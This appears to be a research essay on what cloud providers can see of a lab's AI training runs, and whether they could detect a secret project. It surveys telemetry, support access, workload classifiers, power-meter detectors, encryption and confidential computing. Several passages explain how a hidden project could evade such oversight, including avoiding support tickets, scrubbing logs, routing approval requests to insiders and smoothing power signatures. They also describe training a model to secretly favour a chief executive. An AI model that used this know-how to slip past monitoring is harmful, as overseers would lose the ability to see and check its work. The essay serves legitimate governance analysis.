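| Failures | Power and cooling | Hardware | Hardware and virtual machines | Hardware and jobs | Hardware and jobs |
| Job names and users | No | No | No | Usually | Yes |
| Content it could technically reach | Disks, by physical access | Disks and network traffic | Disks, traffic and memory | Disks, traffic, memory and program logs | All of these, plus stored code and results |

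### What CoreWeave's monitoring shows

CoreWeave markets its monitoring as a selling point. CoreWeave Observe combines records from the hardware, Kubernetes and Slurm, so an engineer can see whether a job stopped because a chip failed. CoreWeave promises customers that "your view is our view" and says that dedicated teams monitor the entire cluster environment.

CoreWeave's *Slurm Job Metrics* describes the dashboard for a single job. The dashboard shows a timeline of the job's state and how hot and busy the GPUs are. It also estimates how many operations the job is performing per second. The software multiplies an ideal speed for that type of chip by the share of time that the chips' tensor cores (the circuits that do most of the AI arithmetic) are busy. For an H100, the assumed speed is 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second. CoreWeave warns that the result isn't a good indicator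 of the work the model is actually doing.

The storage panels usually show a large spike at the start, when the job reads in the model and data, and smaller ones at regular intervals as it saves checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's state that lets the lab restart after a failure without losing all its progress. Anyone looking at the panels can see when the job saves a checkpoint and how much data it writes, but not the model's weights.

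Another panel marks hardware faults on the same timeline. In one example, a group of H100s was running at an estimated 500 quadrillion operations a second when one GPU had a memory error at about 15:15. The scheduler removed that GPU's server, and the job's throughput fell to zero.

CoreWeave has added more monitoring since Heim and colleagues did their interviews. Its *Mission Control and Telemetry Relay* (December 2025) announced a tool for finding stragglers, which are chips that fall behind and make the others wait. The tool plugs into NCCL, the Nvidia software that GPUs use to exchange data during a job, and reports the speed and delay of each kind of exchange. It groups the results by the number of chips taking part, with one panel for groups of 512 or more. These reports are considerably more detailed than the traffic totals on a network switch.

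According to CoreWeave's *Straggler Detection*, the tool is active by default on newer clusters, but a user can turn off its performance metrics with a single setting. The job's panels would then be empty, and anyone who checked them might find that odd for a job on thousands of chips.

Google Cloud has a similar tool called CoMMA. It is on by default in some of the software images Google supplies for its GPU machines, and other Google services can use the data it collects. Customers can disable it, but they then lose the features that find stragglers and frozen jobs. CoMMA works through NCCL, so it doesn't cover Google's own TPUs, which are the subject of Anthropic's largest agreements with Google. Google may well have equivalent records for TPUs, but CoMMA isn't evidence that it does.

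### Who can open which dashboard

TensorWave, one of OpenAI's newer suppliers, divides its monitoring more clearly between customer and provider. Its *Observability, Real-Time Monitoring & Health Checks* offers customers information about their chips, network, storage and Slurm jobs. TensorWave's own teams receive alerts about unusual chip use, power, heat, errors and slow storage. These are its standard products, but OpenAI may have negotiated something different.

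Amazon's cloud, AWS, leaves more of the monitoring to the customer. Its HyperPod service runs clusters for AI training, but AWS's *Observability with AMP and AMG (Slurm only)* describes the monitoring dashboards as an optional addition that the customer sets up. AWS must still keep enough records to bill for the machines and maintain them.

| System | What it shows | Customer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
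| CoreWeave hardware, network and storage dashboards | Server health, power, temperature, traffic | Yes | Yes |
| CoreWeave Slurm dashboards | Jobs, users, chip use | Yes | Probably |
| CoreWeave program and audit logs | Printed messages, requests to Kubernetes | Yes | Stores them, but staff may not routinely read them |
| TensorWave customer monitoring | Chips, network, storage, Slurm jobs | Yes | Sees overlapping signals |
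| TensorWave internal alerts | Unusual chip use, heat, errors | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Google Cloud CoMMA | Exchanges between GPUs | Can save a copy | Yes, unless the customer disables it |
| AWS HyperPod dashboards | Cluster and server metrics | If it sets them up | Has separate internal records |
| Microsoft diagnostic logs | Experiment names, environment variables | Can opt out | Yes, including support engineers |

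CoreWeave's staff can probably see its Slurm dashboards, because CoreWeave hosts them and has teams watching the cluster. It would be surprising if none of its staff could see them, but this isn't certain because CoreWeave's promise of an identical view specifically mentions performance, server status, storage and network metrics, and not job names.

A lab can also share more with its provider than the cluster requires. In 2025 CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, a tool that researchers use to record and plot training runs. CoreWeave sends its hardware alerts to the tool, where they appear on the same charts as the lab's training metrics. A lab that stores these charts on the hosted version is keeping its results on a provider's system, in addition to running its jobs on one, though this doesn't mean that CoreWeave's operations staff can read the charts.

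### What each employee sees

No single employee routinely looks at all these records. Most employees see a small part that relates to their job, and they also handle many other customers and machines.

Account managers work from orders and invoices. For big orders, a sales engineer will also ask how the chips should be connected. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) says that anyone who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider, partly because chips were scarce. A separate order for 5,000 chips would have been well above that number, but a customer drawing chips from a reserved block doesn't need to place an order.

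Capacity planners work with totals. They know how many chips each customer has reserved, where the chips are and when more will arrive. They may also look at how busy a cluster is to predict demand. A planner could tell that a lab was using 98% of the chips it had reserved without needing a list of its jobs.

Data-centre technicians work on individual machines. At eight GPUs per server, the project would run on 625 servers, some of which would probably need repairs within a month. The technician receives a location and a fault, and replaces the part. CoreWeave's cabinet dashboard shows technicians the state of each rack and its cooling system, but almost nothing about who started the job or why. Technicians who remove disks physically handle content, but they don't need to read it.

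Network engineers can learn more, because they look at which servers are exchanging data to find out why a connection is slow. This can show them roughly how far a job extends, even if they never see its name. CoreWeave also records the traffic between each server and the outside internet, including traffic with sites from which a job might download model weights. A network engineer might notice a large transfer to an unfamiliar address. But they are generally looking for faults and congestion, so they may not notice a job that causes neither.

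CoreWeave's FleetOps team watches all of the company's machines for deterioration, and TensorWave's operations teams do similar work. These employees come closest to monitoring jobs continuously. With thousands of servers to watch, they rely heavily on alerts about faults. A secret training run that goes smoothly on healthy machines might not trigger any alert that a person has to read.

The security team sees a different set of records, including door entries, logins and blocked connections. Heim and colleagues note that providers also audit their own employees' access to customer data. The security team is the most likely to notice an intruder who uses a stolen password to start a job on the lab's account, because the login may come from an unusual place or at an unusual time. It is much less likely to notice a project run by the lab's own executives, because their engineers would log in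 normally with permission to use the machines, and the security team has no list of projects the lab's board has approved.

### When a run fails

Support engineers see little of a training job unless it fails, when they can learn a lot about it. A long run will probably have at least one failure. CoreWeave claims that its customers achieve up to 96% "goodput", roughly the share of time that a cluster spends on useful work, against an industry average of 90%. If these marketing figures are about right, a 30-day run would lose between 29 and 72 hours.

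Labs don't need to talk to the provider about most of those interruptions. CoreWeave's software detects a faulty server, stops the scheduler from placing new work on it and arranges a replacement, and the lab restarts training from its last checkpoint. The provider's records will contain the fault and the affected job even if the lab never contacts anyone.

The harder cases are slowdowns with no obvious cause. Suppose the secret run slows to half its speed on the tenth day and no hardware alert explains why. The lab's engineers open a support ticket. To get useful help, they need to say which job is affected, which servers it uses and when the problem began, and they will probably attach error logs. The support engineer now knows that one job uses about 5,000 chips and has been running for ten days. The logs may also contain file names, model settings or the names of the people involved.

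The engineer may then ask to log in. CoreWeave's *Support Access Management* says that staff sometimes connect directly to a customer's physical servers, typically through an account with sudo access. Sudo lets a user run commands with full control of the machine, which on an ordinary server is enough to read its files and inspect the programs running on it. CoreWeave says it looks at customer data only as needed for critical operations, and an engineer testing a network card doesn't need to open a model's weights. But in normal work, a provider's employee has the most direct technical access to the lab's content during these logins.

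Customers can opt in to approving each request by a CoreWeave employee to enter their machines. The employee states which machines they want to enter, with what permissions and why, and someone at the lab with the right role approves or denies the request. A request lapses after two hours without an answer. Access lasts eight hours by default, and CoreWeave keeps a record of the employee's commands for 12 months. It doesn't promise to keep the logs of requests and approvals for the customer, so a lab that wants a permanent record has to export them.

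This approval process could also expose the project inside the lab. CoreWeave emails the request to everyone at the customer who can approve it, and recommends that labs give that role to several people in different time zones. An infrastructure manager who knows nothing about the project could therefore be asked for access to servers that were supposed to be doing something else, and might realize this was strange when CoreWeave's engineer wouldn't.

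People running a secret project would have good reason to avoid contacting support. They could restart the job on other servers, or accept the slowdown and finish late if they had the chips for long enough. If they did contact support, they could remove names from the logs before sending them. The provider would still record the run, but its employees would be less likely to look closely at it.

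## What the provider can work out about a training run

A provider could analyse the hardware records it already keeps for billing and repairs to learn about what a lab is doing. They are good evidence of a job's scale (how much computation it used) and fairly good evidence of its kind (training a model, serving customers or something else), at least when nobody is trying to mislead the provider. They are very poor evidence of its purpose (what the model is supposed to do, and who approved it), and a secret project is worrying because of its purpose.

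### How much computation

A provider can estimate the scale of a job with one formula:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job actually achieves. Suppose a lab rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 5.18 million seconds, and each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. The bill doesn't show utilisation, so an analyst who has only the bill has to allow for 100%:

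20,000 × 10^15 × 5.18 × 10^6 ≈ 10^26 operations.

This is an upper bound, because the lab can't have done more than that on those chips. If the provider has also measured a utilisation of 40%, the estimate falls to about 4 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues call the first approach theoretical and the second empirical. Only the upper bound reaches the level at which US developers once had to report a run.

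A provider that doesn't know which number format a job uses could be wrong about the chips' peak speed by a factor of two. The figure of 10^15 operations per second applies to 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and CoreWeave's dashboard assumes that faster speed. Heim and colleagues give an example in which about 60,000 H100s reach 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak of 10^15, the same inputs give 1.6 × 10^26. Errors of this size matter to a regulator with a fixed threshold, but a provider could still easily tell a frontier run from a small experiment.

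Measuring utilisation is harder than reading a bill, because on a bare-metal machine the provider may not be able to read the chips' counters. It could estimate utilisation from power draw instead, but power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the estimate would need calibrating for each type of chip. Even a good measurement may include operations that contributed nothing to the finished model, such as work the lab had to repeat after a failure.

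The bigger problem is that the bill covers everything a customer runs, which may be hundreds of jobs. The same number of chip-hours could go to one large run, to many small ones or to answering users' questions. The table applies the formula to the example above, to the 5,000-chip hidden project and the block of chips around it, and to a real run. The real run is Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 H100s for 54 days, according to *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The last column assumes 40% utilisation in every case.

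| Case | Chips | Days | Upper bound (operations) | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20,000 | 60 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 54 | 7.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Whole reserved block | 100,000 | 30 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Hidden project in the block | 5,000 | 30 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^24 |

The upper bound for the block is correct, but it is about 50 times the computation in the hidden project, so it doesn't help anyone find the project. To estimate the project's own scale, the provider has to know which chips are working together.

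### Which chips belong to which job

On bare machines the provider may not have the scheduler's list of jobs, but it can reconstruct one from network traffic, as LLMPrism does. Researchers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong built LLMPrism to find faults on a platform that serves hundreds of internal users and partner companies. It has been running there since October 2024.

Chips in one training job exchange data with each other but not with chips in other jobs. The LLMPrism software takes a minute of records from the network switches, including the source, destination, time and size of each transfer, and groups together chips that have exchanged data. Chips inside a single server can also communicate without using a switch, so the software then merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers. Each remaining group should be one job.

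Jiang and colleagues tried this on 2,880 GPUs and found 19 training jobs, which they confirmed with the teams running them. The software can also work out how a lab has divided a model among the chips from the same kind of records. In some arrangements, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model, and they all compare results at the end of each step. In others, the chips hold different layers and pass intermediate results from one to the next in transfers of equal size. LLMPrism classified these connections between chips correctly in all five 1,024-GPU jobs the researchers tested. In another test, it reconstructed the timing of a job's steps to within 0.3%.

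The hidden project would presumably appear as a group of about 5,000 chips that communicate only with each other, and the provider could apply the formula to that group alone. The result would be a much better estimate than the bill allows, and the provider wouldn't need any of the lab's code. But the researchers tested LLMPrism only on jobs they knew were training, run by teams with no reason to hide anything. They did not test whether it could tell training from other work.

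### Whether it is training

The number of chips in use is one clue that a lab is training a model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Serving a model to users can take as many chips, but usually in many smaller groups, and the workload varies with demand.

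When a model answers a question, it only passes the text forward through its layers. In training, the chips then work backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy to process the same amount of text.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether ordinary hardware readings are enough to recognise training. They took nine readings from each chip once a second, including its power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, and covered training, answering queries and jobs unrelated to AI, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a classifier on summaries of each 30 seconds of readings, and it told training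 from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest of the jobs that they had disguised in ways the classifier hadn't seen, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

These are impressive results for such simple readings, but the tests were far smaller than a frontier run. Each job used at most eight GPUs in a single server. The researchers think training on many servers will still be distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much, which is plausible but untested. They didn't test Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which Anthropic uses for training.

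They also assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. That is reasonable if the provider controls the software that takes the readings. On a bare-metal server, though, the lab could send false readings or none.

Another gap concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them and the lab adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. None of the categories in the study's 867 training runs is reinforcement learning. While the model is producing answers, the chips do much the same work as when serving customers, so a classifier might have more trouble identifying this kind of training. A small group secretly altering an existing model could well use this method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to monitor AI chips, warns that training and use may become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike.

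### Reading the power meter

A provider that doesn't trust the chip's own readings can measure electricity outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, answering queries and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The provider owns the machines, so it could in principle fit such probes, but fitting them to 100,000 chips would be a big project.

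Measuring a whole building is easier. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results together, drawing much less power during the exchange. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes the resulting power swings in runs on tens of thousands of GPUs. A Microsoft blog post about the paper, *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (BrijeshW, 2025), says the paper uses production data. So at least one host has measured these swings in real training runs, to protect the electricity grid.

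Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for this rhythm. In tests using only simulated data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false alarm rate of 1%. The researchers note that the meter "detects a periodic schedule, not training itself", so another job with a similar cycle could set it off.

Their method is designed to find the main job in a building. In their model of a whole data centre, that job uses 90% of the AI power, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. Those small jobs are part of the normal background, whether or not the main job is training. A 5,000-chip project on a 100,000-chip campus would also be part of the background.

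The rhythm can also disappear for innocent reasons. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that makes chips draw extra power during the quiet phases, and reports that it completely removed the pulses from training on a large cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says the company deployed similar software and tested it on real training jobs. A flat power reading is therefore weak evidence that nobody is training. But a provider that installs such software for a lab must already know the lab does a lot of training.

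### Does any provider run a classifier on its largest customers?

There doesn't seem to be any public evidence that a cloud provider runs a classifier on its customers. The closest known example is LLMPrism, which detects slow networks. A provider could run a classifier without disclosing it, but it would need a reason to run one.

A cloud provider probably has the technical ability to work out what kind of job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues describe a process in which the provider runs known jobs on each type of cluster it offers, records the readings, and uses them to train a classifier or set simple thresholds. It then asks customers what they plan to run and checks their answers. Heim and colleagues expect providers of large clusters to have the expertise for this, but warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if the provider has to report its suspicions to a regulator.

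Providers' legal reason for identifying large training runs has mostly gone. The 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, would have required US providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. It would not have required them to identify runs by American labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had to report their own.

Providers also have little commercial reason to run such a classifier. Amazon doesn't need one to know that Anthropic trains models on the Rainier campus, and running one would risk offending a customer that has promised it $110 billion. Rahman and Tajdari expect a provider to set their classifier to flag fewer jobs than a regulator would, to avoid bothering customers who had done nothing wrong.

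Even a good classifier might not help much in finding a hidden training run. In the tests, the classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of the periods without training as training. At that rate, 95,000 chips serving customers would produce roughly 2,900 false labels in any half-minute, alongside about 4,950 correct ones from a hidden run on another 5,000 chips. Watching for longer and looking at whole jobs should remove many of these mistakes. But a frontier lab would also be training other models on many of those 95,000 chips, and the classifier would correctly label those approved runs as training too, so its labels would not distinguish the hidden run from them.

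Knowing the kind of job is most useful when the job contradicts something the lab has said. If a contract reserved a cluster for answering customers' questions and the lab spent a month training on 5,000 of its chips, the provider could ask why. If the contract lets the lab use the chips for anything, the provider has no stated use to compare the job with.

### What the run is for

Suppose a lab alters the same model twice, each time on 5,000 chips for 30 days. In the first run, the training examples teach the model to refuse to help people build weapons. In the second, they teach it to secretly favour the chief executive whenever a director asks it for advice. If the examples are similar in number and length, the chips do practically the same arithmetic on different numbers. They use the same amount of memory, draw about the same power and exchange the same amount of data, so even perfect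 hardware readings would not reveal which run was which.

The provider can learn some technical facts about the model. The size of a checkpoint roughly indicates the model's size, and the traffic shows how the lab has divided the model among the chips. According to Heim and colleagues, researchers have trained classifiers that use hardware records to tell ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy. But a lab can use the same design for a harmless model and a dangerous one. To check what data or code a job uses, a provider would currently have to look at it directly.

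In practice, providers may know even less than the research suggests they could. In *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (Canini, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a group that includes two Microsoft researchers argues that shared clouds waste resources because customers and providers tell each other too little. Providers often don't know how the chips in a job communicate, or when a customer changes the job's settings, so they can't adjust the network to suit the job.

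This seems to conflict with LLMPrism, which infers communication patterns from traffic. Both are probably right, since a provider can work out a lot if it builds a tool for the purpose, but it usually hasn't built one. Canini and colleagues also offer an argument and a design without measurements, and they discuss clouds that many customers share. Engineers who help run a cluster for a single lab may know much more.

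The proposed remedy, HarmonAIze, is a system for customers to give providers more information. A lab could specify how often it wants to save checkpoints, for example, or how quickly a model must respond, and the provider would adjust the hardware accordingly. Even under this unusually open arrangement, the lab wouldn't have to explain why it was training the model, because the provider doesn't need to know that to make the job run faster.

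Approval is even harder to observe than the model's intended behaviour. Someone who read all the training examples for the second run would see that the model was meant to favour the chief executive. They still wouldn't know whether the directors had been told, or whether the safety staff had asked for such a model in order to test their detection methods. Safety researchers do sometimes train models to misbehave for this reason. The answer might be in the lab's emails or board minutes, or known only to a few people, and a provider ordinarily has no reason to look for it.

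The provider can ask the lab what the run is for, but the people running a hidden project could truthfully call it research, and nothing the provider could measure would contradict them.

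## Encryption, access controls and confidentiality terms

Reading a lab's data and code would be the most direct way for a provider to find out what a training run is for, but cloud companies have worked hard to stop their own staff from doing that. Labs want these protections because an employee who can read a model's weights may also be able to steal them.

The protections cover content much better than they cover usage records. A provider that can't open any of a lab's files may still know that 5,000 chips have been in use for a month.

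### Encryption and who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Cloud providers offer it for data on disks and for data moving across a network. A technician who removed an encrypted disk from a server could not read its contents without the key.

Whether encryption also keeps out the provider depends on who controls the keys. If the provider creates and stores them, its systems can decrypt the data whenever a job needs it. The lab can instead manage the keys itself, which Google and some Microsoft Azure services allow. It can also keep its keys outside the cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency documentation*, requests for an externally held key can include a justification that the customer can see.

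The chips still have to work on unscrambled data. During training, a server fetches a batch of text from storage, decrypts it, holds it in memory and passes it to the chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that an ordinary machine running a model has the weights and text in readable form in the server's memory and on the links between chips. Someone who controls the hypervisor or the host's operating system could read them at that moment, no matter who holds the keys to the disks. (On a bare machine, the provider's staff would need an account from the lab or physical access.)

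To close this gap, the provider can keep its employees off the host, or the hardware can make the memory unreadable even to people who control the host.

### Hosts that nobody can log in to

In 2017 Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched the Nitro System, which moves networking, storage and most of the work of running virtual machines onto dedicated hardware. AWS says the system gives no one a way to log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or read data on its encrypted disks. Employees doing maintenance can use only a limited set of commands, which AWS logs and audits, and none of these gives access to customer data. AWS says even its most privileged operators can't bypass these restrictions.

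In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to check these claims. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review focused on specific claims that AWS had made. AWS quotes NCC Group as having "found no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" those claims. This is decent evidence that the design gives employees no way in, but weaker evidence about any particular server on a campus that Amazon built years later. AWS paid for the review, although that is normal for this kind of work.

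AWS has since made similar claims for other services, including its managed version of Kubernetes, and commissioned another NCC Group review. It says these systems protect content from "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure".

If Nitro works as AWS describes, an AWS engineer who became suspicious of the 5,000-chip job couldn't open the training data on the host, even if a manager approved it or a government ordered it. The engineer could still learn something if the lab sent over error logs or invited AWS staff into its own systems.

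### Asking the customer first

A provider's staff sometimes need access to content, usually to fix a problem. Microsoft and Google have procedures that let the customer approve or refuse the request.

Microsoft's procedure, Customer Lockbox, isn't on by default. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) recommends that customers enable it, since it costs nothing extra for those with a support plan. It works roughly like this:

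1. The customer opens a support ticket, and a Microsoft engineer tries to fix the problem with standard tools and Microsoft's own records of the service.
2. If those aren't enough, the engineer asks for wider permissions. An automated system checks the request and may also require approval from a manager at Microsoft.
3. If the engineer needs to see customer data, Microsoft emails the people at the customer who can approve this.
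4. One of them reads the request and approves or denies it. If nobody answers within four days, the request lapses and the engineer gets no access.

Microsoft says it doesn't send a Lockbox request in certain emergencies, when a government or court demands data, or when an engineer sees customer data by accident, for instance while capturing network traffic to find a fault. It also doesn't have to ask when it needs urgent access to investigate a security or abuse incident. Microsoft could therefore examine a suspicious job without alerting the executives behind it. But someone at Microsoft would first have to suspect abuse, and training a model on chips rented for that purpose doesn't look suspicious.

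Google also lets customers approve or refuse its employees' access to their data, and gives them a log of that access. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*, each entry records what an employee did with the data, when and why, and the employee's location and job category. When a government asks Google for a customer's data, Google's policy is to tell it to ask the customer.

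These systems are designed to let the lab monitor the provider, and the requests and logs go to the lab. Like CoreWeave's approval requests, these requests and logs could still accidentally reveal a secret project to a manager who doesn't know about it.

People hiding a project could make that less likely. In Azure, many requests go to the owners and designated approvers of a subscription, a separate account within the customer's organisation. The project's leaders could set up a subscription with themselves as the only owners, so that requests limited to it would reach only them. This might not look odd, because Directions on Microsoft advises customers to send requests only to the approvers who need them, so that people don't start ignoring the emails.

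### Encrypting a job while it runs

Confidential computing protects data while a chip is working on it. In the version that Asad and Grunseid tested, which combines Intel processors with Nvidia GPUs, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The lab starts a virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory with keys that the provider's hypervisor never holds.
2. The hardware produces a signed record of the software that has started. This is called attestation. The lab can check the signature against the manufacturer's and confirm that the machine is genuine and runs the expected software.
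3. The GPU produces its own record, and it releases the keys for the session only after the checks succeed.
4. The lab sends in its data and weights. The system encrypts everything that passes between the processor and the GPU, or between GPUs in the same server.

The provider can then supply the machine, power it and charge for it without being able to read the job.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that this works for answering queries on a single H100, with a noticeable delay for users. Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s. With the right settings, the protection reduced the server's speed at answering queries by 1% to 3%, compared with 30% to 40% when the software was badly configured. They work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in a low figure, but they compared protected and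 unprotected runs on the same machine and described their settings in detail.

Training slowed down more because the chips exchange so much data, all of which the system has to encrypt. It took 10% to 13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer in a test with 8-bit numbers. At the 16-bit rates, the 30-day secret project would take 33 or 34 days and cost an extra $0.7 million to $0.9 million. A lab worried about spies or its provider might well pay that.

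But those figures are for a single server, and the secret project needs 625. Chips in different servers normally exchange data through their network cards without involving the main processors. On the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential computing blocks this, so the data has to go from the first chip to its server's main processor, across the network to the other server's main processor, and then to the second chip. The encrypted path between a processor and a chip carries about 10 gigabytes a second.

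Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this would slow down a job on many servers, but a rough estimate is possible. Servers in large training clusters commonly have a network link of about 50 gigabytes a second for each chip, so the detour could make exchanges between servers five times slower. If a job normally spends a fifth of its time on those exchanges, and can't do other work in the meantime, it would take

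0.8 + (0.2 × 5) = 1.8

times as long. The 30-day project would take 54 days.

A lab probably wouldn't accept that for its largest runs. It could use confidential computing today for jobs that fit on one server, such as answering queries or making small changes to a modest model. Asad and Grunseid expect the obstacle to disappear once GPUs and network cards can both join the protected area directly, but the necessary hardware and drivers weren't yet available on the system they tested. They also didn't test Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so their results provide little evidence about much of Anthropic's training.

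*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that manufacturers' security claims for such hardware generally exclude physical attacks.

Confidential computing also removes some usage records. Nvidia's detailed performance tools turn off in this mode, because precise timings could reveal something about the data. A provider's monitoring software can't look inside the protected machine unless the lab installs it there, so the provider would lose the messages a training program prints, and perhaps its readings of how busy each chip is. It would keep network traffic totals and power readings. Power use fell slightly in the training test because the chips spent more time waiting for data, but a power meter would still show that they were working.

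### What providers may do with usage records

Under Microsoft's support procedure, its engineers can consult what the company calls "service generated data" without sending a Lockbox request. They need the customer's approval only for customer data.

Google and Amazon make their strongest promises about customer data. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency and Access Approval* promises that "Customer data is not accessed for any reason other than to fulfill contractual obligations". AWS says its maintenance commands don't give an operator "the ability to access customer data on the EC2 server" (EC2 is Amazon's server rental service). Neither promise stops the company from recording how many servers a lab has and how long it uses them, which it needs to know for billing.

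Besides billing, repairs and catching fraud, providers use those records to market new services to customers and to meet legal obligations, according to Heim and colleagues. Providers share some records with other companies, for instance to prevent fraud or reduce credit risk, and with governments that make an enforceable request. Heim and colleagues describe the providers as a group, so an individual company's policy may be narrower.

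It would be quite normal for an account manager to study a lab's usage to sell it more capacity. The usage records might later help uncover a secret project if a director or a government already suspected one and wanted evidence of when a run took place and how big it was.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have agreed to terms that differ from their providers' published policies. Labs that spend billions of dollars can negotiate their own terms, and they have reason to, because their providers sell competing models. A lab could insist that its provider use the records only for billing and repairs, or keep them away from the teams that develop competing models. It could also agree to share more than usual. Anthropic has published some redacted contracts, but most of the labs' terms are not public, so it's hard to know how much the standard policies matter.

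### The provider's staff as possible thieves

Security advisers to labs tend to see a provider's employee with access to the lab's systems as a risk, which is sensible for a lab that wants to keep its model weights from foreign spies.

Much of this advice builds on a framework in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the think tank RAND. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The framework has five security levels, based on how capable an attacker a lab could resist. A lab at the highest level, SL5, could plausibly thwart the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

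*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, sets out what a lab would have to build to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for a task force that includes security staff from frontier labs and data-centre companies. Its main use case is a lab close to fully automating AI research, a stage at which a secret project might also be most dangerous.

Several of their requirements would shut out a provider's employees. AI chips would have to be able to block access from the host computer, whatever software it was running. The lab's most sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks, so a provider couldn't monitor them from its own offices. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the secure areas unescorted, and they would always have to be in pairs. Everyone else, including vendors, would need a constant escort, and the lab would log what they did.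 A technician could still replace a faulty part, but would have little chance to look around.

RAND's newer *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways a lab's research methods could leak, including as ideas that people carry away in their heads. The experts consulted thought that many of the most feasible ways involved people, and casual conversation is one of the main examples. The paper recommends compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that fewer people know the whole of it.

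Casual conversation is also one of the likelier ways for a provider's engineer to hear about a secret project. A lab that trains its staff not to discuss their work with outsiders protects its research, but also makes it less likely that an outsider could report such a project. I can't see how such a rule could stop only the harmful conversations, because neither the lab's engineer nor the provider's knows in advance which ones those are.

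Strong security could create new witnesses inside the lab, though. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise sensitive operations on protected models, at least one of them with the highest clearance. They also want labs to test and sign any code before it runs with direct access to the weights. A small group that wanted to alter a protected model would have to get past the staff who do these checks, who can read the code and know far more about the lab than a provider does.

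This helps only if the colleagues are independent and can see enough. The lab decides which models need protection, so it might leave out a new secret model. Its executives may also choose who holds the highest clearance. In a strictly compartmentalised lab, someone who signs a piece of code may not know what the rest of the project does.

### Sealing the content and leaving the records visible

Labs might be able to keep their training runs secure and still have an outside observer if they hid the content from the cloud provider but let it see usage records. Heim and colleagues base their proposals for regulation on something like this arrangement.

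This mostly works with the protections that labs can buy today. The table shows what each protection hides and what it leaves visible. The last row is an estimate because it describes a facility that a lab would have to build.

| Protection | What it hides from the provider | What the provider can still record |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted disks with keys the lab controls | Stored data and checkpoints | Nearly all usage records |
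| Hosts with no operator log-in | Memory and encrypted disks | Servers, hours, traffic and power |
| Customer approval | Content, unless the lab agrees or an exception applies | Nearly all usage records |
| Confidential computing | Data, code and weights during the job, and printed messages | Servers, hours, traffic totals and power |
| A facility built to SL5 | All content and most technical records | The contract, the building and total electricity use |

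The remaining records are much better evidence of a job's scale than of its purpose. The provider would lose the error logs, job names and support sessions from which an employee might learn by chance what the project was for.

Labs may also want to hide their usage records. A competitor could use the size and length of a training run to judge roughly how ambitious the lab's next model is, and Anthropic's three biggest cloud providers are all competitors. Thiergart and colleagues want secure areas to have power equipment that stops outsiders from learning about a job by analysing the electricity supply. The same equipment could defeat the kind of detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed to find the rhythm of training in a building's power use. It couldn't hide the total electricity use, which has to be billed, but a total for the whole campus wouldn't reveal the project.

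So the reply is fairly strong at the security level labs can now buy from a cloud provider, but it gets weaker as labs approach SL5.

Attestation might offer a better compromise. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more development, confidential computing could let a lab prove specific facts about a job without revealing the rest. The hardware already produces a signed record of the software a machine has started. A lab could send these records to its directors or an outside evaluator, who would check them against a list of approved software, so the provider wouldn't need to read anything.

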